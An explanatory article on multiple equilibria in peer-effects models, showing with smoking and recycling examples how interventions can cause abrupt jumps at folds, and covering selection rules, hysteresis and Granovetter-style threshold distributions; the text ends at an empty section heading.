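# Multiple equilibria in peer-effects models and jumps in the effects of interventions

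## Peer effects, equilibria and causal effects

A peer effect is the influence of the people around someone on what that person does or what happens to them. Economists and sociologists have looked for such effects in smoking, drinking, school results, crime and vaccination, often under the name "social interactions". Peer effects matter when planning an intervention because they spread its consequences to people who never received it. For example, if a pupil takes an anti-smoking course and quits, her friends have one fewer smoker to join.

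When peer influence is strong, the same pupils, with the same tastes and facing the same cigarette prices, may settle into a pattern in which few of them smoke or one in which many do. Economists call each pattern an equilibrium because it can last, with each pupil's choice fitting what the others are choosing. As an intervention reaches more of the school, smoking may change little until the high-smoking pattern can no longer last, and then fall all at once. A researcher who tries the intervention at only one scale can easily miss such a jump, which is a large change in the outcome caused by a very small change in the share of people who receive the intervention.

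### Assignments and potential outcomes

Two friends, Ana and Ben, may each receive a course that makes smoking less attractive. An assignment is a list of who receives the course, so there are four possible assignments. The treated share is the fraction of the population that receives the course, which here is zero, one half or one. A potential outcome is what a person would do under a given assignment, so Ana has four. With *n* people there are 2ⁿ assignments, so each pupil in a class of twenty has 1,048,576 potential outcomes. Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin (2026), in *Average versus expected causal effects under interference*, picture the potential outcomes as a table with a row for each person and a column for each assignment. An experiment reveals only the column for the assignment that was carried out.

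The usual analysis of a randomised trial shrinks this table to two potential outcomes per person, one with the treatment and one without. It does this by assuming that one person's treatment affects only that person, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption. The average difference between the two outcomes is then "the" effect of the treatment. This assumption fails when there is interference, meaning that someone's outcome depends on what other people received. For example, if Ben smokes mainly because his friend Ana does, a course that stops Ana from smoking also changes Ben's smoking, even though his own treatment is the same as before. We then can't state the effect of the course on Ben without saying what Ana received.

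### Influence through treatment and through behaviour

Ana's course can affect Ben in two ways. She may pass on what she learned, so that Ben responds to her treatment whether or not she goes on smoking. Or Ben may respond to her smoking itself. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, made the corresponding distinction for observational data. A teenager's decision to drop out of school may vary with the social background of the other pupils (an exogenous effect) or with how many of them drop out (an endogenous effect). A friend's treatment is exogenous, since the experimenter sets it and it does not react to anything.

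People's behaviour responds to their friends' behaviour. When Ben smokes less because Ana does, Ana has less company and may cut down further, and Ben's other friends, whom Ana has never met, may cut down as well. Menzel (2025), in *Fixed-Population Causal Inference for Models of Equilibrium*, points out that a person's outcome can therefore depend on treatments far away in the network even if everyone responds only to close friends. A summary such as "the number of friends who took the course" will generally miss part of this dependence.

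To illustrate the feedback, suppose each friend smokes 10 cigarettes a day, plus half the number the other smokes, minus 4 if they have taken the course. If neither takes it, both smoke 20, because 10 plus half of 20 is 20. If only Ana takes it, she drops to 16, Ben responds by dropping to 18, Ana goes to 15, Ben to 17.5, and Ana to 14.75. The changes keep shrinking, and the numbers approach 14⅔ for Ana and 17⅓ for Ben, the only pair that satisfies both rules.

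Mathematicians call such a resting place a fixed point. In general notation,

Y = h(D, Y),

where D is the assignment, Y is the list of everyone's outcomes, and h is the rule by which each person responds. Y stands on both sides because other people's outcomes go into each person's choice and each person's choice comes out of it. Nothing guarantees that a solution exists. If each friend added the whole of the other's number instead of half, Ana would have to smoke ten more than Ben while Ben smoked ten more than Ana.

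The response rule h is the structural form of the model. It determines, for example, how much Ana would smoke if Ben smoked 12 cigarettes a day. The reduced form maps assignments to outcomes once everyone has adjusted, so it determines how much Ana smokes if she alone takes the course. With Ben's smoking held fixed, the course lowers Ana's smoking by 4 cigarettes a day. In the reduced form it lowers her smoking by 5⅓, because Ben smokes less in response and Ana then cuts down further. An experimenter who controls D and leaves Y to the participants observes consequences of the reduced form, and needs further assumptions to recover h.

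The equation also assumes that people respond to what the others actually do. Kline and Tamer (2017), in *Econometric Analysis of Models with Social Interactions*, find this more plausible in small groups whose members know one another. In a large, fairly anonymous group, people respond to what they expect others to do, so Blume, Durlauf and colleagues (2010), in *Identification of Social Interactions*, define equilibrium as a state in which those expectations match the group's actual behaviour. People may also fail to reach any equilibrium. In an example from Kline and Tamer, two people in close contact each expect the other to get vaccinated, so neither does.

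### Four causal effects

The direct effect is the average effect of a person's own treatment on that person's outcome, with everyone else's assignment held fixed. In the cigarette example it is −5⅓. The spillover effect is the effect of other people's treatment on a person's outcome. In the example, Ana's course changes Ben's smoking by −2⅔. The full marginal effect is the change in the population's average outcome per unit increase in the treated share, after everyone has adjusted. Ana's course raises the treated share by one half and lowers average smoking from 20 to 16, so the full marginal effect is −8. The total effect is the difference in average outcome between treating everyone and treating no one. If both friends take the course, they smoke 12 each, so the total effect is also −8. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025), a review, also calls the total effect the global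 average treatment effect and the total treatment effect.

The direct and spillover effects here add up to the full marginal effect. This follows from a theorem in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* (Hu, Li and Wager, 2021), which covers experiments that randomize each person's treatment independently. Whatever form the interference takes, the average direct effect plus the average effect of one person's treatment on all the others combined equals the marginal effect of raising everyone's probability of treatment. In a large population, that is the full marginal effect at the experiment's treated share.

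The full marginal effect at one treated share need not equal the total effect, which is the effect of raising the treated share from zero to one. The two are equal in the cigarette example because its response rule is a straight line, so the full marginal effect is −8 at every treated share. The social multiplier, the factor by which mutual influence enlarges an initial change in behaviour, is also constant in this example. The course reduces smoking by 4 cigarettes if the friend's smoking stays fixed and by 8 after full adjustment, so the multiplier is two.

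"Everyone else's assignment held fixed" does not specify which assignment, and researchers choose differently. Karwa and colleagues define their direct treatment effect with no exposure to other people's treatment. Hu and colleagues average over the assignments that the coin tosses could have produced. Menzel fixes the others at the assignment realised in the experiment and calls the resulting effects contingent, because their size may depend on that assignment. All three definitions give −5⅓ when responses are linear, but they give different values when people face a yes-or-no choice.

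### Several equilibria

Suppose now that Ana and Ben each either smoke or don't. Each gives smoking a score of −1, adds 2 if the friend smokes, subtracts 1.5 after taking the course, and smokes if the total is above zero. Suppose also that neither takes the course. If neither smokes, each has a score of −1 and does not want to start. If both smoke, each has a score of +1 and does not want to stop. The equilibrium set, meaning all the equilibria possible under a given assignment, therefore has two members. Kline and Tamer observe that the reduced form then no longer gives a single outcome for each assignment.

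Economists call whatever determines which equilibrium occurs the selection rule. It could be last year's habits, a popular pupil's example or chance. Menzel treats it as part of the causal mechanism, outside the experimenter's control, so potential outcomes exist only once a selection rule is given. Suppose the rule is that the friends both smoke whenever that is an equilibrium. If Ana takes the course, her score is −0.5 even when Ben smokes, so she stops. Ben then has no company, so he stops too.

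| Who takes the course | Who smokes | Average direct effect at this assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Both | −1 |
| One friend | Neither | −½ |
| Both | Neither | 0 |

The total effect is −1, because both friends smoke without the course and neither smokes if both take it. The direct effect ranges from −1 to 0 depending on who took the course, since someone whose friend has stopped would not smoke anyway. If each friend takes the course with probability π, the full marginal effect is −2(1 − π), which goes from −2 at π = 0 to 0 at π = 1. All these effects are zero under a different selection rule, by which the friends smoke only if there is no equilibrium in which they don't.

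Mutual reinforcement can produce several equilibria but does not guarantee them. If a friend's smoking added 0.5 to the score instead of 2, the only equilibrium would be that neither smokes. Glaeser and Scheinkman (2001), in *Non-Market Interactions*, show that several equilibria require sufficiently nonlinear responses and people who differ only moderately. The second condition makes sense because in a school where most pupils would smoke or abstain whatever their friends did, few pupils' choices would depend on their friends. Several equilibria can also arise without reinforcement. When one vaccination protects both people in a close pair, each would rather the other got it, and there are two equilibria, each with exactly one person vaccinated.

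Multiple equilibria may be common in practice. Bisin, Moro and Topa (2011), in *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria in Economies*, fitted a model of smoking to data on American pupils from the 1994–95 school year. At their estimates, 40 of the 41 schools they simulated had more than one equilibrium, and being in equilibria above the lowest one raised smoking by about 15 percent on average. This count comes from the fitted model, and they did not observe any school switching between equilibria. They also did not account for smokers choosing other smokers as friends, which can look like peer influence, though in preliminary follow-up work, accounting for it reduced their estimates only a little.

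Some equilibria would not survive a disturbance. In a very large group with the same scores, where each person responds to the share of the others who smoke, everyone has a threshold of one half. The threshold is the share of peers who must act before a person acts too. Nobody smoking, everybody smoking and exactly half smoking are all equilibria, the last because everyone is then indifferent. If a few people start smoking when nobody else does, they are far below their threshold and stop again. If a few extra people start when exactly half smoke, the share rises above everyone's threshold and the whole group ends up smoking.

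An equilibrium is stable if a small disturbance causes a response smaller than the disturbance, so that behaviour returns to the equilibrium, and unstable if the response is larger. Groups do not stay at an unstable equilibrium, but it separates the starting points that lead to little smoking from those that lead to a lot. As the treated share rises, a stable equilibrium and the unstable one next to it can move together until they merge and disappear, at a treated share called the fold. A group that was at the stable equilibrium then jumps to a different level of smoking.

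### Origins

The economist Thomas Schelling brought thresholds into the study of group behaviour around 1970. In his models, people leave a neighbourhood once too few residents are of their own race, and mild individual preferences produce sharp segregation. The sociologist Mark Granovetter then let thresholds differ from person to person and applied the idea to riots. In 1993, Manski examined what researchers can learn about peer influence from data on behaviour. A group's average is made up of its members' choices, so a researcher who sees the two move together cannot easily tell whether the group influences the individual. Manski named this the reflection problem. In *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions* (2001), William Brock and Steven Durlauf combined the two lines of work in a statistical model of yes-or-no choices by people who want to conform. The model has several equilibria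 once the desire to conform exceeds a critical strength. Blume and colleagues later argued that this multiplicity, a familiar nuisance in other branches of economics, makes peer influence easier to detect because linear models cannot produce it.

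## A worked example: two stable smoking rates in one school

The case of Ana and Ben carries over to a whole school with a little more arithmetic. Menzel describes one in which each student's choice depends on how many of the others smoke. A student smokes if the score

α + βD + γT

is above zero. Here α is the student's own taste for smoking, D is 1 for a student who takes an anti-smoking course and 0 for anyone else, and T is the share of the other students who smoke. The course has strength β = −1, and the influence of the other students has strength γ = 1. A fifth of the students have α = 1.2. The other four fifths, whom Menzel calls followers, have α = −0.5.

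For a student with α = 1.2, the score is 1.2 + T without the course and 0.2 + T with it. Both are positive whatever the others do, so these students always smoke and the course doesn't change their behaviour. A follower who takes the course has a score of −1.5 + T, which is at most −0.5 because T can't exceed 1, so treated followers never smoke. An untreated follower has a score of T − 0.5 and smokes only if more than half of the other students do. The untreated followers are the only students whose behaviour depends on the rest of the school, and they all have this same threshold.

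### The equilibrium set

Let q be the share of all students who are followers and take the course. Untreated followers make up 0.8 − q of the school. If none of them smokes, the smoking rate is 20 percent. That is below their threshold, so none wants to start, and this is an equilibrium at every q. If they all smoke, the rate is 0.2 + 0.8 − q, or 1 − q. They want to keep smoking only if that is more than half, so this second equilibrium exists only when q is below 0.5.

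A state in which exactly half the school smokes lies between the two stable rates. Each untreated follower then has a score of zero. Menzel's rule makes such a student abstain, but if indifferent students may either smoke or abstain, a rate of 50 percent can also sustain itself in a very large school. For this, a share 0.3/(0.8 − q) of the untreated followers must smoke, which raises the school's rate from 20 to 50 percent. This state is unstable, like the half-smoking state in the very large group with a threshold of one half.

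| q | Low equilibrium | Unstable state | Untreated followers who smoke in the unstable state | High equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 37.5% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| 0.49 | 20% | 50% | 97% | 51% |
| 0.6 | 20% | none | none | none |

As q rises, the high equilibrium falls towards the unstable state while the low equilibrium stays at 20 percent. The high equilibrium and the unstable state meet and disappear at q = 0.5, the fold. Above 0.5, the school's smoking rate can settle only at 20 percent.

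Menzel's example raises the treated share from 0.4 to 0.6, which cuts smoking from 60 to 20 percent if the school is always at its highest equilibrium. Menzel describes 0.4 and 0.6 as shares of the followers, but the smoking rates and the stated limit of one half are correct only for shares of all students. If 40 percent and then 60 percent of the followers took the course, smoking would fall from 68 to 52 percent, and the high equilibrium would last until 62.5 percent of them had taken it.

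If the school gives the course only to followers, q equals the treated share. But a school cannot usually tell who the followers are. If it draws names from the whole student body, about a fifth of the places go to students who will smoke anyway. Then q is about 0.8 times the treated share, and the fold lies at a treated share of 62.5 percent.

Who gets the places can matter as much as how many there are, as Menzel also notes. Suppose the school has places for 60 percent of its students and fills them all. If followers take all the places, q is 0.6 and smoking falls to 20 percent. If always-smokers take the first places and followers get the rest, q is 0.4 and 60 percent of the school can go on smoking.

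### The middle state in a finite school

In a finite school, the middle state is never an equilibrium in which each student definitely smokes or abstains, even when the numbers of students are whole. Menzel counts it as an equilibrium "subject to integer constraints", meaning that those numbers must be whole. Suppose k students smoke, including some but not all of the untreated followers. An untreated follower who smokes sees k − 1 other smokers, and one who abstains sees k. Both have the same threshold, so if k − 1 smokers are enough to keep the first smoking, k are enough to make the second start.

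In a school of 100 with q = 0.2, there are 20 always-smokers, 20 treated followers and 60 untreated followers. If 30 of the untreated followers smoke, the school has 50 smokers. Each of those 30 sees 49 smokers among the 99 other students, just under half, and wants to stop. Each of the 30 untreated followers who abstain sees 50, just over half, and wants to start. If a smoking follower stops first, 49 smokers remain, so the abstainers no longer want to start and the other smoking followers stop one by one until only the 20 always-smokers are left. If an abstainer starts first, there are 51 smokers and the number climbs to 80. If everyone acts at once, the two groups swap places, the total stays at 50, and they could keep swapping forever.

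The school also has a mixed equilibrium, in which students choose at random. If each of the 60 untreated followers smokes with probability one half, each expects 20 + 59 × ½ = 49.5 smokers among the other 99 students. That is exactly half, so each is indifferent between smoking and not smoking. This equilibrium is also unstable. *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements* proves this for games in which, as here, one person's doing more of something makes the others want to do more of it. The proof covers a broad class of ways in which people might learn from one another's behaviour.

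### Selection rules

Below the fold the school has two stable smoking rates, and the scores do not determine which one will occur. Krauth (2004), in *Simulation-based estimation of peer effects*, uses the same kind of score for groups of friends and finds that any peer influence produces several equilibria in at least some groups. Krauth defines a selection rule as a function that assigns each equilibrium a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one and any pattern that is not an equilibrium getting zero. Krauth considers rules that always pick the lowest equilibrium, always pick the highest, or give every equilibrium the same chance.

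If the highest equilibrium always occurs, the smoking rate is 1 − q up to the fold, where it drops from 50 to 20 percent. Before the fold, each treated follower reduces the number of smokers by one, because the remaining followers still have more smoking peers than they need to keep smoking. The total effect of the course is a fall of 80 percentage points. If the lowest equilibrium always occurs, the smoking rate is 20 percent at every q and the total effect is zero, because the only smokers are those the course cannot stop.

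Under the equal-chance rule, the average smoking rate over many such schools is 60 percent at q = 0, 40 percent at q = 0.4, 35.5 percent at q = 0.49 and 20 percent beyond the fold. At the fold the average drops by 15 points, half the jump in a school at its high equilibrium. At q = 0.4, half the schools have 60 percent smoking and the other half have 20, so no school is at the average. Counting the middle state as a third equilibrium would raise the predicted average at q = 0.4 from 40 to 43 percent.

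Some games have no highest or lowest equilibrium. In the vaccination example, one person is vaccinated in each of the two equilibria, so neither is higher. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, studied games in which each person gains more from raising their own activity when the others raise theirs. They proved that such a game always has a largest equilibrium, in which everyone does at least as much as in any other, and a smallest one. People who adapt to one another in any of a wide range of ways eventually stay between the two, as the students who keep swapping places at 50 percent do. Milgrom and Roberts also gave conditions under which both equilibria move in only one direction as an outside influence grows. In the school, a course that only lowers scores therefore cannot raise smoking under the highest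 or the lowest rule. The movement can still be abrupt, and in this school the largest equilibrium moves by 30 points at once.

The two extreme rules also correspond to different starting points for the students. *Inference in Models of Discrete Choice with Social Interactions Using Network Data* (2019) treats selection as a process in which people start with some initial choices and respond to one another repeatedly until nobody wants to change. If everyone in the school of 100 smokes at first and 20 followers get the course, those 20 stop. Each remaining follower still sees 79 smokers among 99 schoolmates, so the school settles at 80 smokers, its highest equilibrium. If nobody smokes at first, the always-smokers start, no follower joins them, and the school settles at its lowest equilibrium. A researcher who assumes one of the two rules is in effect assuming that the school starts afresh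 from the corresponding extreme under every assignment.

The intervention may also affect which equilibrium is selected. Menzel allows for this in a model with smooth responses, using a selection rule that maps each assignment to one of the equilibria. *Sharp bounds for within-household encouragement designs with interference* (2025) does something similar for programmes that people can take up as couples. When two spouses' decisions have more than one equilibrium, the probability of each may depend on who received an offer. In the school, the launch of the course might persuade followers that smoking is going out of fashion. Smoking could then drop from 70 to 20 percent at q = 0.3, well short of the fold.

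### Dependence on history

It may be more natural to assume that students keep last term's pattern if they can do so with small adjustments, since schools do not start afresh every term. Romero (2011), in *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, formally assumes that as some condition of the game changes, players stay with their current equilibrium for as long as they can follow it without a jump.

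Suppose everyone in the school smokes and there is no course. As the school raises q to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.49, smoking falls to 80, 60 and 51 percent, and at 0.6 it is 20 percent. The school then withdraws the course in the same steps. The high equilibrium exists again once q is below 0.5, but at 20 percent too few students smoke for any untreated follower to start, so smoking stays at 20 percent even at q = 0. At q = 0.2, the smoking rate is therefore 80 percent when the school is expanding the course and 20 percent when it is withdrawing it, although tastes and the students on the course are the same.

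Romero calls this dependence on the path hysteresis, a term also used for magnets. In Romero's example curve, the high state vanishes when a parameter rises past 0.58, and the low state vanishes when it falls below 0.42. A system that has dropped to the low state therefore returns only after the parameter has fallen well below the point where the drop occurred. The school is an extreme case because its low equilibrium exists at every q. Even with no course, bringing smoking back in a school of 100 would take 31 followers starting at about the same time, or a rise of about 0.3 in every follower's taste for smoking.

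Under the stay-near rule, a student's outcome depends on the school's past smoking pattern as well as on who takes the course. In the table of potential outcomes, the column in which nobody takes the course would need two entries for every follower, smoking before the programme and abstaining after it. If the school introduces the programme only once, a researcher can treat the starting pattern as a fixed feature of the population, so that each assignment leads to one outcome. If the programme changes from term to term, each column has to stand for a sequence of assignments. The effects also depend on the starting pattern. A course for every student lowers smoking by 80 percentage points in a school where everyone smokes, but has no effect in a school with the same students where the rate is already 20 percent.

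Romero's laboratory experiments suggest that the past does matter in this way, at least in small groups. Students at Purdue University played 60 rounds in fixed groups of four. In each round a player chose high or low effort, and high effort paid off only if all four chose it. Romero moved the cost of effort gradually up and down, so that every group faced the same intermediate cost twice. In groups that started at a low cost, all four players chose high effort in 85 percent of the rounds at the intermediate cost, compared with 13 percent in groups that started at a high cost. When the cost for the latter groups kept falling and then returned to the intermediate level, the figure rose to 69 percent, so the temporary cut had left many of them in a better equilibrium.

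The groups that began with a low cost of effort fit the stay-near rule less well. Their cost rose until low effort by everyone was the only equilibrium, then returned to the intermediate level. Under the rule they should have stayed at low effort, but they managed high effort in 56 percent of those rounds, perhaps because they remembered that it had worked before. Some players were clearly reluctant to give it up. When the cost was just below the point where high effort stopped paying, 42 of 64 players still chose it, though it could earn them only four cents more than the safe choice and would cost them $4.44 if one other player dropped out. So players' choices depended on more of the past than the most recent equilibrium, and a model of a real school might need more of its history than last term's smoking rate.

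Comparing groups that reached different equilibria on their own can overstate the force of precedent. *How large looms the ghost of the past?* reports experiments with the stag hunt, a game in which players do best by cooperating but are safer acting alone. The experimenter randomised which precedent the players had. Precedent mattered, but less than naturally arising differences between groups would have implied, partly because players differ in their attitude to risk. A group that played safe before may do so again because its members are cautious, rather than because of the precedent. Similarly, comparing schools with high and low past smoking would mix the force of habit with lasting differences in the students' tastes.

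If a school stays near its previous smoking rate when conditions change, a planner can lower smoking permanently with a temporary programme. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) sets out a "hysteresis mechanism" of this kind for games with two players and two choices each. The designer changes the conditions of the game, waits for the players to move to the socially best equilibrium, and then restores the original conditions. In the school of 100, this would mean teaching 50 followers once. Under the highest-equilibrium rule, the school would have to keep them on the course permanently, because smoking would return to 100 percent as soon as they left it. Both rules give the same smoking rates as q rises from zero in a school where everyone smokes, so a researcher who only saw the programme expand could not tell which one applied.

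### What one more course can do

The equilibrium set changes abruptly at q = 0.5 under every selection rule, because the change depends only on the students' scores. Smoking itself jumps there under the highest-equilibrium rule, and also in a school that began with everyone smoking and stays as close as possible to its previous rate. It does not jump there in a school that is already at 20 percent. Smoking can also jump at another value of q, as it does if the launch of the course changes what students expect of one another. A school close to the fold may even tip by chance. With 45 treated followers in a school of 100, 55 students smoke at the high equilibrium, and if six of the untreated followers happen to quit in the same week, the remaining untreated followers will quit too.

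The claim that one more course causes the jump is stronger, because it compares two assignments that differ in a single student. In the school of 100, whether it holds depends on exact counts of students. An untreated follower smokes if at least 50 of the other 99 students do.

| Treated followers | Smokers if every untreated follower smokes | Smokers each of those followers sees | Smokers at the highest equilibrium |
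|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 52 | 51 | 52 |
| 49 | 51 | 50 | 51 |
| 50 | 50 | 49 | 20 |
| 51 | 49 | 48 | 20 |

If the highest equilibrium occurs, treating the fiftieth follower reduces the number of smokers from 51 to 20. Only one of the 31 students who stop took the course. In a school of 1,000, treating the five hundredth follower reduces the number from 501 to 200. One student is a smaller share of a larger school, but the smoking rate still falls by about 30 percentage points.

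The fiftieth student is no different from the 49 before. If any one of the 50 had not taken the course, 51 students would still be smoking. Each course therefore reduces the number of smokers by 31, given the other 49. These reductions add up to 1,550 in a school with only 80 followers, so near the fold the effects of single courses do not sum to the effect of the programme.

The extra student also has to be a follower, since the course has no effect on an always-smoker. Suppose the school fills 62 places by lottery. On average 49.6 of them go to followers, and in about half of the possible draws at least 50 do. If the highest equilibrium occurs each time, 20 students smoke when at least 50 followers get places, and 51 or more smoke otherwise. A planner who knows only that 62 percent of students are treated cannot predict which will happen.

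An experiment on one side of the fold would reveal little about the other side, because with 40 treated followers each course removes just one smoker, and with 60 the direct effect is zero. Each course up to the forty-ninth lowers the smoking rate by the same small amount only because all the followers have the same threshold. If their thresholds differed, some followers would stop smoking before others, and the effects of each course would begin to spread before the school reached the fold.

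## Models with a continuous spread of thresholds

All the followers in the school respond to the same smoking rate, which keeps the arithmetic simple but is unlikely in a real group. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each with a different threshold. One person will riot even if nobody else does, another will join one rioter, another will join two, and so on up to a person who joins only when the other 99 have. The first person breaks a window, the second joins, then the third, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

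Granovetter then replaced the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2, which raises the average threshold from 49.5 to 49.51. The person with a threshold of 0 still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a lone rioter, so the riot ends there. Granovetter expected newspapers to describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

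The swap adds an equilibrium. In the original crowd, the only equilibrium is a full riot, because at any smaller size the next person is ready to join. In the altered crowd, a full riot is still an equilibrium, but so is a single rioter, and a crowd that starts out calm stops there. If an agitator persuades any one of the 99 bystanders to riot whatever the others do, the two rioters are enough for the people with threshold 2 to join, and everyone else follows. Treating 1 percent of the crowd thus raises the number of rioters from 1 to 100.

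### The response curve

For a large group it is easier to work with the distribution of thresholds than with a list of them. Let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is at most r. If a share r of the group is acting now, a share F(r) will act next, and Granovetter's crowd comes to rest where F(r) = r. Now suppose that an intervention makes a share s of the group act unconditionally, and that the organisers choose these people without regard to their thresholds. The remaining 1 − s still respond to the others, so at an equilibrium

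r = s + (1 − s)F(r).

Here s is the treated share and r is the active share, the share of the whole group that acts. For example, a town might sign up some households to recycle regardless of what others do, while each remaining household starts recycling once enough of the town does.

The equilibria are easiest to find on a graph with the share of households now recycling on the horizontal axis and the share that will recycle in response on the vertical axis. The right-hand side of the equation is a rising curve, and the equilibria lie where it crosses the diagonal on which the two shares are equal. Where the curve is above the diagonal, more households are willing to recycle than now do, so recycling spreads. Where it is below, recycling shrinks. A crossing is therefore stable if the curve passes from above the diagonal to below it as r increases, and unstable if it passes from below to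 above. If only the treated households recycle at first, recycling will rise to the first crossing and stop there.

If most thresholds are near the middle, the curve is S-shaped, steep in the middle and flat at both ends, where few households have their thresholds. Such a curve can cross the diagonal at a low stable point, an unstable point in the middle and a high stable point. Raising s lifts the left of the curve, while the right-hand end stays fixed at the point where everyone recycles. The dip below the diagonal gets shallower and the two lower crossings move together until they meet at the fold, where the curve only touches the diagonal. With slightly more treatment, the dip disappears and recycling rises to the high equilibrium.

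Where the curve touches the diagonal, its slope is 1, the same as the diagonal's. The slope of the curve is (1 − s)f(r), where f is the density of thresholds, a measure of how many households have thresholds close to r. The fold therefore satisfies both the equilibrium equation and (1 − s)f(r) = 1. This second condition means that one more recycling household prompts one other to start, on average.

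A change in the spread of thresholds can push a group over a fold, as a treatment can. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25, and varied only the standard deviation. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the equilibrium number of rioters climbs gradually to about six. The number then jumps to nearly 100, and declines slowly towards 50 as the spread widens further. Because the mean stays at 25, a survey of average attitudes would not detect any change. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Thomas Schelling worked with a smooth distribution of preferences at about the same time, and his main finding was that several equilibria can exist.

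### A case with an exact solution

*Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2026) gives a distribution for which the fold can be found with simple algebra. It belongs to the Beta family, a set of distributions between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. When both are 2, the density is f(r) = 6r(1 − r), a symmetrical hump centred on one half, and F(r) = 3r² − 2r³. Half the households need to see at least half the town recycling, and fewer than 3 percent have a threshold below 10 percent.

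Subtracting both sides of the equilibrium equation from 1 gives 1 − r = (1 − s)(1 − F(r)). For this distribution 1 − F(r) equals (1 − r)²(1 + 2r), so r = 1 is always a solution: if everyone recycles, everyone is content to continue. Dividing by 1 − r and rearranging leaves

2r² − r + s/(1 − s) = 0,

which has the solutions

r = ¼ [1 ± √((1 − 9s)/(1 − s))].

The minus sign gives the low stable equilibrium and the plus sign gives the unstable one. At s = 1/9 the square root is zero and both equilibria equal ¼. For larger s there is no real solution, so only r = 1 remains. In a town that has treated just under 11.1 percent of its households, about a quarter of all households recycle, and treating slightly more raises that share to 100 percent.

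| Treated share | Low equilibrium | Unstable state | Direct effect | Social multiplier | Full marginal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 44% | 0.99 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 17% | 33% | 0.93 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 11% | 22% | 28% | 0.87 | 13.7 | 11.9 |

Raising the share treated from 5 to 10 percent adds about 11 percentage points to the share that recycles, going from 10 to 11 percent adds nearly 6, and going from 11 to 12 percent adds 78.

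The final climb can be slow. Suppose that in each round, households respond to the share that recycled in the round before. At a treated share of 12 percent, just past the fold, about 26 percent of the town recycles after ten rounds, 36 percent after twenty and 98 percent after thirty. Each round adds little around r = ¼ because the curve is still very close to the diagonal there. Between the ninth and tenth rounds the share rises by less than one percentage point, so an evaluator who measured recycling then could easily conclude that the town had reached equilibrium.

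### The growing multiplier

The last three columns of the table come from asking how r changes when s rises slightly. Differentiating the equilibrium equation gives

full marginal effect = (1 − F(r)) × 1/(1 − (1 − s)f(r)).

The first factor is the direct effect. A treated household certainly recycles, while an untreated one recycles with probability F(r), and in a large town one household barely changes what the others see. The second factor is the social multiplier. At a treated share of 10 percent, (1 − s)f(r) is 0.75, so each additional recycling household prompts another 0.75 on average. Each of those prompts 0.75 more, and so on, for a total of 1 + 0.75 + 0.56 + … = 4. As the treated share approaches the fold, the number prompted by each additional recycling household approaches one, and the sum grows without limit.

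A randomised trial that compares treated with untreated households measures the direct effect. All treated households recycle, as do 1 percent of untreated households when the treated share is 5 percent and 13 percent when it is 11 percent. The full marginal effect rises eightfold between these two shares, but the gap between the groups shrinks by about 12 points, which would look like a minor loss of effectiveness. At 11 percent, almost all of the full marginal effect comes through other households. The theorem of Hu and colleagues implies that one treated household adds about 11 other recycling households.

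So the multiplier can serve as a warning sign if someone measures how the whole town's recycling responds to small changes in the treated share. Ishikawa and Fontanari show that near the fold, the distance between the low equilibrium and its final value of ¼ shrinks with the square root of the remaining distance in s. The full marginal effect therefore doubles each time the remaining distance falls to a quarter of its previous value, and 1 divided by the square of the full marginal effect falls in a nearly straight line to zero at the fold. In the table, this quantity is 0.47 at 5 percent treated and 0.07 at 10 percent. The line through those two points reaches zero at 10.9 percent, close to the true value of 11.1, even though recycling at the two points is only 6 and 17 percent.

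The slope of the response depends on how many people have thresholds near the current level of behaviour. In the school, nobody does until the fold, where every untreated follower does. The multiplier therefore stays at 1 right up to the fold, with no warning. A steadily growing response is evidence that a fold may be near, but a fold can also be near when the response is constant.

### Distributions without a jump

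Some spreads of thresholds never produce a jump. Ishikawa and Fontanari find that, in the Beta family, the result depends heavily on the households that are hardest to persuade. If thresholds pile up sharply at 100 percent, each treated share has a single stable equilibrium, which rises smoothly with the treated share. For example, when the Beta parameters are 1 and ½, the share of households that recycle is r = 2s − s², where s is the treated share, so treating 10 percent of the town gets 19 percent to recycle. The multiplier is 2 at every treated share, and the full marginal effect falls steadily from 2 to zero as the treated share rises.

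When the two numbers are 2 and 1, the density rises in a straight line towards high thresholds, and F(r) = r². The low equilibrium is then r = s/(1 − s), which reaches 100 percent at s = ½ without a jump. The multiplier, 1/(1 − 2s), still grows without limit as s approaches ½. But the direct effect shrinks to zero because nearly everyone is already recycling, so the full marginal effect only rises from 1 to 4. A large multiplier is therefore not a reliable warning of a jump unless the full marginal effect also grows without limit.

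If both numbers are above 1, the density has one hump and falls to zero at each end, and a town that starts with little recycling always reaches a fold as the treated share rises. If both are 1, thresholds are evenly spread and the response curve at s = 0 lies on the diagonal. Any share of recycling households is then an equilibrium without treatment, and any positive treated share, however small, eventually converts the whole town. This is the large-group version of Granovetter's crowd, and it explains why replacing one person had such a large effect there.

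In all these cases every threshold lies between 0 and 100 percent. Real groups also contain people who would act whatever others did and people who never would, and enough of them can rule out a fold. If the density of thresholds stays below 1 everywhere, there is no fold at any treated share. With a bell curve, that happens once the standard deviation exceeds about 40 points, whatever the mean. For threshold models, this makes precise Glaeser and Scheinkman's condition for multiple equilibria, that people must not differ too much. The critical strength of the desire to conform plays the same role in Brock and Durlauf's logit model.

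### Chance in finite groups

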